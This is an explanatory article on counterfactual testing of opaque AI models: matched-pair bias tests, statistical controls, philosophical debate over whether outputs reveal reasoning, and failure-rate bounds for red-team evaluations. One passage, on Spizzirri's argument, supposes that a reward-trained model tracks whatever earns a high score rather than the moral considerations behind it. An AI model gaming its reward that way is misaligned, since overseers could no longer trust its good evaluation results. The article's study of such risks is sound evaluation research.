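# Counterfactual testing of opaque AI models: what changing the input can show about a model's reasoning

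## What a counterfactual test is and what it is asked to show

A counterfactual test, or probe, of an AI model is an experiment on the model's input. A tester takes a case, such as a loan application or a patient's history, changes one thing in it, gives both versions to the model and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ and the tester can rule out chance, the change caused the difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call the method counterfactual prompting when the model is a large language model, one trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Researchers use it to look for demographic bias and to check whether the reasoning a model writes out has anything to do with its answer.

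The tester needs only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs and read outputs without seeing anything in between. Software engineers have long tested programs this way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the practice to language models with a method called CheckList, which they could run on commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon through the paid access available to any customer.

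### Why models are opaque

Often the obstacle is secrecy. A language model consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and many companies sell the model's answers but don't release the weights. They disclose little else that would help an outsider. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 developers on a 100-point scale for openness about how they build and distribute their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, but most of the developers scored in both years also lost points. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

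Publishing a model's weights does not solve the problem, because nobody can yet work out the model's reasons from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers choose the training procedure but not what the model learns from it. A single artificial neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Most current methods for tracing a computation through the network explain the choice of one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a researcher who finds one pathway usually cannot tell whether others contributed. So a bank that runs an open model on its own machines can inspect all of the model's internals, meaning its weights and the activity inside it during a decision, and still not know why the model turned an applicant down.

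Behavioural tests avoid this difficulty because they don't require examining the model's internals. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) add in *Machine Psychology* that behaviour is what users encounter and care about, and that behavioural experiments, unlike analyses of a network's internals, get no harder as models grow.

### Effects, and the three basic tests

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, because it normally picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore treat the model as a function from an input to a probability distribution over outputs, and one answer as a single draw from that distribution.

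This gives a clean definition of what a factor does. Take a loan application in two versions, $x_A$ and $x_B$, which differ only in the factor under test. Such a pair is a matched pair. The effect of the factor on that application is

$$P(\text{approve} \mid x_A) - P(\text{approve} \mid x_B),$$

the difference in the probability of approval between the two versions. The effect across a set of applications is the average of these differences.

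A factor can have an effect in this sense without changing any decision the tester sees. If the probability of a "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues observed this when they had two Qwen3 models choose between "professor" and "nurse" based on short professional biographies. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. Yet in the larger model, the rewrite flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did. They could see the shift because they could read the model's probabilities directly. Providers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities, in which case the tester has to estimate them by running the same input many times.

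Whether a change to the input should change the output depends on the task. A factor is relevant if it should affect the output by the standards of the task, as an applicant's debts should affect a lending decision, and irrelevant if it should not. The same factor can be relevant in some cases and not others. A patient's sex should not affect the treatment of a sprained wrist, but it matters when ovarian cancer is suspected. This is why the clinical cases that Yang and colleagues re-examined exclude conditions specific to one sex.

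The simplest test changes an irrelevant factor and checks whether the output stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test. They swapped place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's sentiment model of the time changed its classification of 20.8% of the tweets, and Microsoft's changed 7.0%.

A directional test changes a relevant factor and checks whether the output moves in the expected direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make a model rate its sentiment as more positive. With such negative additions, Google's model failed 34.6% of the time and Microsoft's 0.8%. These 2019 systems have long been overtaken, but the test design has hardly changed. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for the original tweet, only how the two outputs should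 relate.

Counterfactual tests are most useful when no one can say what the right answer is, which software testers call the oracle problem. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a set of rules for how answers should stay consistent when a question changes form. For example, a model should give the same answer whether it is asked if men or women are more intelligent, or if women or men are.

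Consistency checks extend the idea to several answers at once. If a model ranks one applicant above a second and the second above a third, it should rank the first above the third. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such checks on a model that judged whether two questions were duplicates. The model changed its verdict on 4.4% of pairs when they reversed the order of the questions, and it broke a rule of logical implication in 9.7% of cases. According to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a single violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent is hard for most properties. Even a perfectly consistent model could give answers that are all wrong.

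### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 loan applications and submits two versions of each, A and B, to a model. The model approves 70 only in version A and 40 only in version B. It makes the same decision on both versions of the other 890. The table shows 600 of these as approvals and 290 as refusals, but that split is arbitrary.

| | Approves version B | Refuses version B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
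| **Approves version A** | 600 | 70 | 670 |
| **Refuses version A** | 40 | 290 | 330 |
| **Total** | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is 67% for version A and 64% for version B, so the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. It comes entirely from the 110 discordant pairs, the applications whose two versions received different decisions, since (70 − 40)/1,000 = 0.03.

Could a gap of that size be luck? The usual tool for paired yes-or-no data is McNemar's test, which throws the 890 agreeing pairs away. If the factor had no effect, a discordant pair would be as likely to favour A as B. The number favouring A would then behave like the number of heads in 110 tosses of a fair coin: about 55, give or take 5. The tester observed 70. McNemar's statistic measures the imbalance as

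$$\frac{(70-40)^2}{70+40} = \frac{900}{110} \approx 8.2.$$

If there were no effect, a value at least this large would occur about 4 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.004). The 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly 1 to 5 percentage points.

The exact version of the test, which uses the coin-tossing probabilities themselves instead of an approximation, gives a p-value closer to 0.006 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared variants of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found the exact one too cautious. The choice makes little difference at this sample size.

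The pairing matters much more. Applications differ from one another far more than the two versions of one application do, and matched pairs remove that variation. If the tester had sent version A of 1,000 applications and version B of 1,000 different ones, and got the same 67% and 64%, the p-value would have been about 0.16, which is not statistically significant.

How bad the result is depends on which factor changed. If A and B differ only in a first name that suggests the applicant's sex, the model has failed an invariance test, even though 89% of its decisions stayed the same. If version A reports a much higher income, the effect is in the right direction, but 3 points is suspiciously small, and the higher income seems to have hurt 40 applicants.

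### Flips that happen by chance

"Seems to have" is needed because some of the 110 flips may have come from random sampling rather than the change in input. If the model approves an application with probability 0.9 in either version, the two answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For a borderline application, with a probability of 0.5, they will differ half the time. To interpret the raw count, the tester therefore needs to know how many flips the model produces when the input stays the same.

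The remedy is a repeated-prompt control, in which the tester sends the unaltered prompt again. Suppose the tester resubmits version A of all 1,000 applications and 80 decisions change. The 11% flip rate between A and B is then much less striking, because two runs of A alone differ by 8%. The 3-point effect still holds, since chance flips are equally likely in either direction and McNemar's test depends only on the imbalance between the two. But the tester can no longer say of any one of the 70 applicants that the factor caused the denial. That would take many draws of both versions of that person's application, and over 2,000 of each to pin down a 3-point effect on a borderline case. This is why testers usually average over many cases and say little about any one of them.

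The control can also strengthen a result by showing that sampling noise cannot account for it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) inserted cues into prompts to sway the moral choices of five models, then re-ran the cue-free prompts to measure how much the answers changed without cues. On triage decisions, the cues moved choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points without them. On a set of everyday dilemmas, the figures were 12.3 and 2.5.

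Many models have a temperature setting, and setting it to zero should make the model always pick the likeliest token, but this does not always remove the randomness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% with Meta's llama3.1-8b. Those figures count any difference in wording, so a yes-or-no decision would presumably flip less often. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) identifies one cause as the way graphics processors run calculations in parallel. Users cannot set the temperature at all on some models, including GPT-5.

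When the output is free text rather than a decision, the tester cannot count flips and must measure how much the answers differ. Rauba and colleagues sample multiple answers to both the original and the altered prompt. They score how similar in meaning the original prompt's answers are to one another and to the altered prompt's answers, then measure the gap between the two sets of scores. To find out whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the gap. If few of the shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, the change in the input had an effect. If many do, the tester has not detected a shift in meaning, though the similarity score may have missed one.

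Repeating the prompt controls for randomness in the output, but not for models' tendency to react to almost any edit. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. In a second set of experiments, on clinical triage, they compared 24 effects with both the noise from repeated prompts and the effect of a paraphrase. Fourteen exceeded the noise, but 12 of those did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a cruder control for sensitivity to edits. For each case, the researchers made 20 random word substitutions, equal in length to the real edit and in the same part of the text, and checked whether the real edit flipped the verdict more often than these did.

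A tester therefore needs both controls to attribute an effect to the factor itself. Yang and colleagues concede that paraphrase is an imperfect control, because rewording a medical history can slightly change its meaning, which makes the threshold for attributing an effect to the factor too high.

### Counterfactual explanations and self-reports

Readers may also know the word "counterfactual" from a proposal about the rights of people subject to automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that someone refused a loan should be told, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan if it had been £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time, and they noted that none of this requires explaining the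 system's internal logic.

Both practices depend on facts about how a different input would have changed the output. A tester chooses the change in advance and observes its effect on the outcome, usually over many cases, whereas the writer of an explanation starts from the outcome one applicant wanted and searches for the smallest change to that applicant's input that would produce it. An explanation can be true even when the system is bad. A lender whose model penalises certain first names could correctly tell the applicant about the £45,000, and the applicant would learn nothing about the names.

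Asking a model what it would have done on a different input is quicker than testing it, but the answer is only another output and may be false. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict, for example, whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000, and then asked each model to alter the person's details so that its prediction would change. When the researchers gave the model the altered details in a fresh conversation, its prediction on the income task changed about 97% of the time, largely because the models made bigger alterations than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest alteration that would work, the success rate fell to 36%. Chance is a poor explanation for these failures, since for one of the models, 91% of the failed alterations also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.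 A model's reports about itself therefore need testing too, and a counterfactual test is one way to do that.

### Three claims

People who run counterfactual tests, or cite them, draw conclusions of very different strength from the same numbers.

The most modest claim, the pattern claim, is that the model's outputs on the tested inputs followed a defensible pattern, changing in the right direction with relevant factors and staying the same when irrelevant ones changed. A matched-pair experiment tests one factor, so even this claim requires many experiments and agreement about which factors are relevant. With both, a careful tester can settle it, because it covers only a finite set of inputs.

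The generalisation claim is that the pattern will hold on inputs nobody has tested. The p-value in the loan example is some evidence for this, but only for further applications from the same source, in the same format, to the same version of the model. A bank that relies on the result next year, or in another country, is assuming more than the statistics support. Barez and colleagues argue that whether good behaviour under evaluation carries over to real use depends on which mechanism the model has learned, and that behavioural evaluation cannot identify that mechanism.

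The third claim, about reasoning, is that the model produced its outputs because of the relevant considerations. Suppose a model approves fewer applicants as their debts rise. It may be working out whether they can afford the repayments, or it may have learned from its training text that large debts and refusals tend to occur together. Both would lead to similar decisions on ordinary applications. Hagendorff and colleagues borrow the standard response from experimental psychology, which is to find a case in which the rival accounts predict different behaviour and add controls until only one of them fits. How far this can go without examining the model's internals is disputed. The following sections test each of the three claims, starting with whether the reasoning claim is needed if a defensible pattern has already been shown.

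## Whether a defensible pattern of outputs is enough

A bank that has shown its lending model's outputs follow a defensible pattern still does not know why the model approves any applicant. But Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a model that is reliable and whose decisions they can justify, even if nobody can explain how it works. If they are right, knowing the model's reasoning matters much less than it seems to, and counterfactual tests could supply most of the evidence that lenders and hospitals need.

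### Justification without explanation

The argument starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action between normative reasons, which count in favour of a decision, and motivating reasons, which actually moved the person who made it. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motive explains his donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. A decision can also have excellent reasons in its favour that played no part in producing it.

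One premise is that trust does not require understanding. People have relied on paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. People trust a drug because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them. Understanding also doesn't guarantee trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants on accepted grounds, but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who saw exactly how it worked would trust it less.

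A further premise is that nobody can access a large model's motivating reasons. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining individual decisions, approximate the complex model around one case with a much simpler one and present the simple model's workings as the explanation. Babic and colleagues consider the result a rationalisation. They compare the simple model to a straight line laid against a curve, which it can match at one point but not everywhere. The weights the tool reports for one refused applicant may be wrong for the next.

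The moral premise is that what matters about a decision is whether good normative reasons support it. The analogy is with an appeals judge. American appeal courts usually accept the trial court's findings of fact and look for legal errors and unsound reasoning. They don't investigate whether the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, privately favours the police. Similarly, whether the phrase "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act covers wetlands depends on the statute and on facts about wetlands, not on whether the judge wants to protect them.

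If this is correct, people can justify a model's decisions without knowing anything about its motivating reasons. To justify a patient's place in a queue for kidneys, they would consider how badly the patient needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long the patient would probably live afterwards. They might also insist that race and religion play no part in the ranking. This requirement doesn't fit the argument well, because it concerns what went into the decision and not just how people can justify it. But a tester can check it from outside, at least in part, by changing the patient's race in the input and seeing whether the ranking changes.

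Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison with appeal courts has a gap, because evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant. It would presumably be relevant even if an honest judge could have reached the same verdict, so motivating reasons sometimes count. A defender could reply that the problem with a bribed judge is the pattern of rulings, since the judge would have ruled the other way if the other side had paid. That explains much of what is wrong with bribery, but probably not all of it, because most people would want a retrial even if the bribe had made no difference to the verdict.

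On a stronger version of the view, transparency adds nothing of value once a good justification is available. Its defenders point out that models often work from proxies. In one of their examples, a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man with late-stage cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. The man comes from a culture centred on food, and chemotherapy would stop him enjoying it. Knowing how the treatment would affect his eating would help him choose, but knowing that the model used his ethnicity would not. They add that an auditor checks whether a human banker's stated grounds were reasonable and consistently applied, without reading the banker's mind.

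Both arguments assume that a competent person reads the justification and can overrule the model. If the output takes effect automatically, nobody can act on the better reasons, and the case for the system has to rest on how the model itself behaves.

### One decision or many

A single output is easy to justify after the fact. Suppose one lender refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 35% of income, and another sets the limit at 40%. Both rules are reasonable. Now suppose a model applies the 35% limit to applicants with foreign-sounding names and the 40% limit to everyone else. A loan officer who saw the files one at a time might agree with every decision, because each one follows a reasonable rule. The unfairness appears only when someone submits the same application, with repayments at 38% of income, once under a foreign-sounding name and once under a name that isn't.

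Babic and colleagues describe an extreme kidney queue that raises the same problem. The first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the next 50 go to healthy Black patients in their twenties. They write that it is hard to see how anyone could justify this order, but suggest that it might have come from a lottery, which some people would consider fair whatever the result. A random ordering would put those particular 50 patients in the top 50 places about once in $10^{29}$ tries. Still, we cannot prove from this queue alone how it was produced, and a few more queues from the same system would be far more informative.

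The argument for justifiability therefore depends on a pattern of outputs. Babic and colleagues ask for a model that is reliable as well as justifiable, and reliability can only be judged over many decisions, just as one cured headache would not show that paracetamol works. The argument also depends on the generalisation claim, because next year's patients and applicants are not the ones in the test.

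The pattern also has to hold over time. In another of their examples, a hospital in a flu outbreak treats the sickest patients first, finds that this has produced a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest first. The final total may look balanced, but the hospital still owes people an explanation for changing its rule halfway through. A tester could detect the switch by submitting the same cases before and after it, but not by looking only at pooled results.

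The red sports car example shows a limit of this approach. Testers could find the penalty without seeing the algorithm's rules by using a matched pair that differed only in the patient's car, but they would have to think of varying the car. Anyone who could read the rules would easily see the penalty. A claim about the pattern of outputs covers only the factors that testers chose to examine, and an opaque model may depend on one that would never occur to them.

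### A machine that answers from a table

The classic argument against inferring intelligence from behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* attacks the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined a list of every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which at least one party talks sense. A person can type only finitely many sentences in that time, so the list is finite, and a very large, well-funded team could in principle write it.

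The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the second line. When the person replies, it keeps only the conversations that match all three lines so far, picks one and types out the fourth. To keep the personality consistent, the programmers might write every reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would have given it. The machine could chat for an hour about anything, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

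This directly challenges counterfactual testing. Block defends psychologism, his term for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. His definition covers what a system would have done with different inputs as well as what it did. His table already contains a sensible reply to every variation a tester might type, so the machine would pass any matched-pair test of good sense within the hour. If Block is right, the pattern claim could be true of every possible input while the reasoning claim was false. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes.

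An obvious reply is that no such table could exist. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts 100 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

Even if we left out gibberish and only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be $10^{100}$ prompts of 100 tokens, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which is less than one bit for each of the $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible prompts of three tokens.

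Block's claim is about what intelligence is, and a machine that nobody could ever build can still be a counterexample to a definition, so the arithmetic does not refute him. But it does change what we can infer from a real system's answers. If a model answers well on a wide range of prompts that nobody could have foreseen, it cannot be looking each of them up.

A lookup table could pass a fixed test, however, because 1,000 loan applications in two versions each would need only 2,000 entries. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no principle to learn. A model whose training data included the test could therefore pass by recalling the answers. They propose taking as the null hypothesis that a model works like Block's machine, and rejecting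 it only on evidence. They conclude that language models can reproduce long stretches of their training text but can also blend patterns from it flexibly into new outputs.

Ruling out the table still leaves many other shortcuts, and Block's paper describes two. One is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words and ranked them, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" would prompt a stock question about the user's father. The other is a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, which makes his play look brilliant in both games.

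A lending model might use a similar trick, such as counting the phrase "missed payment". It would react correctly to most changes in an applicant's record, on any number of new applications, but it would mark down someone who had "never had a missed payment". The size argument doesn't rule out shortcuts like this, because they take up almost no space. Unlike Block's table, though, they fail in some cases. Jones's trick, for example, fails if one grandmaster is removed. A tester can look for the case that breaks a particular shortcut, but only if they already suspect that shortcut.

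### Responding to reasons

A theory of moral responsibility gives counterfactual tests a more important role. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed their account of "guidance control" in 1998, and *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies it to AI. On this account, people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as the action came from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. For example, someone who washes their hands before cooking would normally skip it if the tap water were contaminated, but a person with a severe compulsion might wash them anyway.

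In this theory, then, what an agent would do if the reasons were different is part of control as well as evidence for it, so a directional test measures part of control directly. But one successful test is not enough, because in Spizzirri's summary the agent must recognise the morally relevant features of a situation, respond appropriately to different reasons and keep its values coherent across varied contexts. Fischer and Ravizza's condition also applies to the mechanism that actually produced the action, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot be sure that the same mechanism handled both versions of a case.

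Spizzirri objects that a system could respond to reasons in this functional sense and still lack the process that matters. A lookup table that returns 2 for "1+1" gives the same output as a calculator, but only the calculator does arithmetic. Developers commonly train language models to score well with a reward model, a second system that predicts which outputs people will prefer. Spizzirri argues that a model trained this way may be sensitive to whatever earns a high score rather than to the moral considerations the score stands for. These two kinds of sensitivity would produce the same outputs in training but different outputs elsewhere. In this view, genuine responsiveness requires a continuing connection to human moral practice, and freezing the model after training cuts that connection.

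The first half of this objection is a doubt about how a model will generalise to new situations, which testers can investigate. The second half is harder to assess. Spizzirri concedes that the paper offers no criteria for telling genuine responsiveness from a sophisticated imitation in any given system. Training by reward doesn't settle the question either. Parents teach children honesty with praise and punishment, and some of those children grow up to tell the truth because they think they owe it to people.

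Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) raise a broader objection in *How LLMs Might Think*. They argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate one thing with another and never infer. As part of their case, they say that telling a model that Baltimore is not in Texas gives it a normative reason to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas, but that this fact can be the model's motivating reason only if the model believes it. Any beliefs a model has are plausibly stored in its weights, which a conversation doesn't change. If this is correct, nothing in a prompt can ever be a model's motivating reason, and changing the prompt could never support the reasoning claim in its full philosophical sense.

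The weak point is the idea that beliefs must be in the weights. A clerk can refuse a loan because of a figure that she reads, uses and forgets within a minute, and a model's temporary internal activity might play a similar role. A tester can also make a more modest claim about the model's reasoning, that the relevant consideration and not some stand-in for it determined the output, without taking a view on whether models have beliefs.

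### What it takes to act on a reason

Even the modest version needs an account of what it means for an output to occur because of a reason. For beliefs, epistemologists call the corresponding link the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes it as the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. This relation distinguishes the good reasons a person merely has from those that help to justify the belief.

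Keith Lehrer's much-debated example shows why the difference matters. A superstitious lawyer has a client who committed seven murders, and everyone thinks the client committed an eighth. The lawyer reads in his fortune-telling cards that the client is innocent of the eighth, and believes it. Later he finds a complicated but sound argument, based on the evidence, for the same conclusion. But the wish to see all eight murders solved is so strong that only his faith in the cards keeps him believing it. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, because the belief rests solely on the cards.

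The lawyer resembles an opaque model with a justifiable output. In both cases there is a good argument for the conclusion, but something else produced it. A court could properly acquit the client on the strength of that argument, but it would be unwise to trust the lawyer's judgement about the next client.

A person's disposition to revise or abandon a belief on losing a reason is neither sufficient nor necessary for the belief to be based on that reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an account on which a belief is based on a reason if the person has this disposition. The account fits an obvious test, which is to take the reason away and see whether the person still holds the belief.

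Counterfactual dependence is not sufficient to make something a reason. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. He now believes that his leg hurts. He would not believe this if he had not seen Sylvia, but seeing her is not his reason for believing it. Similarly, a model's output could depend on an applicant's debts only because listing more debts makes the application longer and the model reacts to the length. Yang and colleagues found that a paraphrase changed medical answers almost as often as a change of gender did, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

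A factor can be one of the reasons for a decision even if the decision does not depend on it. For example, a woman might take an umbrella both because the forecast predicts rain and because the sky is black, when either reason would have been enough. She would still have taken it if the forecast had been dry, yet the forecast was one of her reasons. Likewise, a model might refuse an applicant both for having no income and for having enormous debts. It would still refuse without the debts, so a test that changed only the debts would wrongly suggest that they played no part. This effect, called masking, can hide bad reasons as easily as good ones.

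Philosophers have tried to repair the causal account of basing by saying more about how the reason must cause the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin McCain requires a direct cause, which excludes the Sylvia case because the scald comes between the reason and the belief. John Turri requires the causal link to display one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. Ru Ye requires the person to believe that the reason supports the conclusion, and that belief must help explain why the reason leads to the conclusion. Blake-Turner observes that defenders of causal accounts, in both epistemology and the philosophy of action, have begun to appeal to dispositions to solve the problem.

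All these repairs concern how the reason leads to the belief, but a single counterfactual test shows only whether changing the input changes the output. A series of tests can narrow down how the input leads to the output. If a model's decisions change with the amount of debt when the length of the application is fixed, but not with the length when the debt is fixed, length is no longer a plausible explanation, though others may remain.

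### Which purposes need the reasoning claim

People who contest a decision usually don't need to establish how the model reasoned. They need to show that the decision broke a standard or that the system treats similar people differently, and evidence that its outputs don't follow the claimed pattern is enough for that. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that counterfactual explanations leave people dependent on a system whose reasons they still don't know. She wants governments to justify the whole system by politically agreed standards, including the way it distributes benefits and burdens. One of her examples is a 2025 US policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. The government revoked visas without showing the students any evidence. To challenge such a policy, the public needs to know what standard the government applied and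 how well the system meets it, and neither requires knowing the model's motivating reasons.

An individual complaint can require more than a defensible pattern of outputs. An applicant who says "you refused me because of my name" is making a causal claim about one decision, which is harder to establish than an average effect. Even a clear result would show only that the decision depended on the name, not that the model based the decision on it. Showing dependence may be enough for the applicant, since a lender should not let a name affect the decision by any route. If the complaint is about bad faith, the relevant motives will generally be those of the people who built or deployed the model.

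Relying on a system requires the generalisation claim. The reasoning claim is useful but not strictly necessary. A hospital that uses a model on the same sort of patients as in the tests, and keeps checking the results, is much like a doctor who prescribes paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. The hospital can use the model even if it relies on a shortcut, provided the shortcut is stable. The more new cases differ from the tested ones, the more it matters which considerations determine the outputs. A model that refuses loans because the applicant cannot afford the repayments should handle an unusual application correctly, while one that counts occurrences of "missed payment" may not.

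Attributing competence to a model does require a claim about its reasoning. Anyone who says that a model understands credit risk, or that it has moral competence and not merely good moral performance, is making a claim about how it reaches its answers. A spectator is right to admire Jones's moves, which are as good as any grandmaster's. But to learn whether Jones can play chess, the spectator would have to compare the two games or watch him play a third opponent on his own.

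## What tests of inputs and outputs cannot tell apart

People who test AI models often lack a test as decisive as making Jones, the copying chess player, face a third opponent. Sometimes such a test exists, but nobody has thought of it or has the resources to run it. For some pairs of mechanisms, no such test exists, so further testing of inputs and outputs will never tell them apart.

### Mechanisms that give the same answers

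Suppose one lending model refuses anyone whose monthly debt repayments exceed 40% of income, and another refuses anyone whose monthly repayments exceed £1,000. A tester varies the repayments on a large batch of applications, all from people who earn £2,500 a month. Since 40% of £2,500 is £1,000, the two models give the same answer on every application, and would do so however many more the tester tried at that income.

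Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, prove the general point for tests of whether the reasoning a model writes out actually produced its answer, but the proof works for any property of a model. Let $R(M)$ be the full record of how a mechanism $M$ responds to every input change available to the tester, and let $g$ be the procedure that turns this record into a verdict. The verdict depends on the mechanism only through the record, so

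$$R(M_1) = R(M_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R(M_1)) = g(R(M_2)).$$

A cleverer procedure doesn't help, because the result holds for every $g$. Repeating the prompts doesn't help either, because if the model's answers vary at random, $R(M)$ already contains the probability of each answer.

As Mohammad and colleagues note, the tester needs either a richer set of changes or information from inside the model. In the lending example, varying income is enough to distinguish the two models. If someone earns £5,000 and repays £1,500, the model with the 40% limit approves the application and the one with the £1,000 limit refuses it. This eliminates one candidate, but the tests so far don't rule out a third model that applies the 40% limit to incomes up to £10,000 a month and refuses everyone who earns more.

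In *SILICA*, Xu and Guan (2026) give a small example of such narrowing. They defined 256 miniature languages that differ in eight yes-or-no features of vocabulary and grammar. A published rule excluded half of them, and each of three dictionary entries halved the remainder, leaving 16. All 16 languages translate the word "helu" as "fox", but eight put the subject first in a sentence and eight put the verb first. The evidence therefore settles what "helu" means, but it doesn't identify the language or give any information about its word order.

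Similarly, if every mechanism that fits a lender's test results would also treat next year's applicants correctly, the lender could accept the generalisation claim without knowing which mechanism its model uses. But Xu and Guan could check every mechanism that fit their results only because they had a complete list of candidates, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

This problem does not affect the pattern claim, which concerns only the outputs on the tested inputs. It threatens the generalisation claim whenever different possible mechanisms give the same outputs on the tested changes but different outputs elsewhere. Testers can reduce that risk by trying a wider range of changes. More testing cannot fully remove the problem for the reasoning claim, because two mechanisms can give the same output for every possible input. The difference between them may be trivial, as when one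 program divides repayments by income and another multiplies income by 0.4. It is more significant if one of them is Block's table of stored replies. In either case, evidence that distinguishes them has to come from something other than the outputs, such as the model's internals or the impossible size of the table.

### What a run without failures shows

A tester can run even the right test only so many times. Suppose a tester draws 300 applications at random, changes only the first name in each, and finds that the model's decision never changes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 0.0099$, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a bank with a million applicants, that still allows up to about 10,000 failures.

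Medical researchers simplify this calculation with the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ after no events in $n$ trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule when a drug trial detects no cases of a suspected side effect, because finding no cases cannot show that the drug never causes the side effect. It also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

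*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests in which people try to get harmful outputs from a model. A bound of 1% on the failure rate takes 299 clean trials. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995, which is more prompts than there are in any of the eight test sets Kaur examined. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set. Kaur doesn't conclude that clean results are worthless. By the same formulas, a model with a failure rate of 0.5% is nearly 14 times as likely to pass 520 trials as one with a rate of 1%, so passing them all is evidence for the lower rate.

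These figures assume that the trials are independent, and counterfactual tests often break this assumption because testers build many cases from a few templates. If the 300 applications consist of 30 letters with ten names each, and the results for the same letter have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by

$$1 + (10-1) \times 0.1 = 1.9.$$

The tester then has the equivalent of about 158 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

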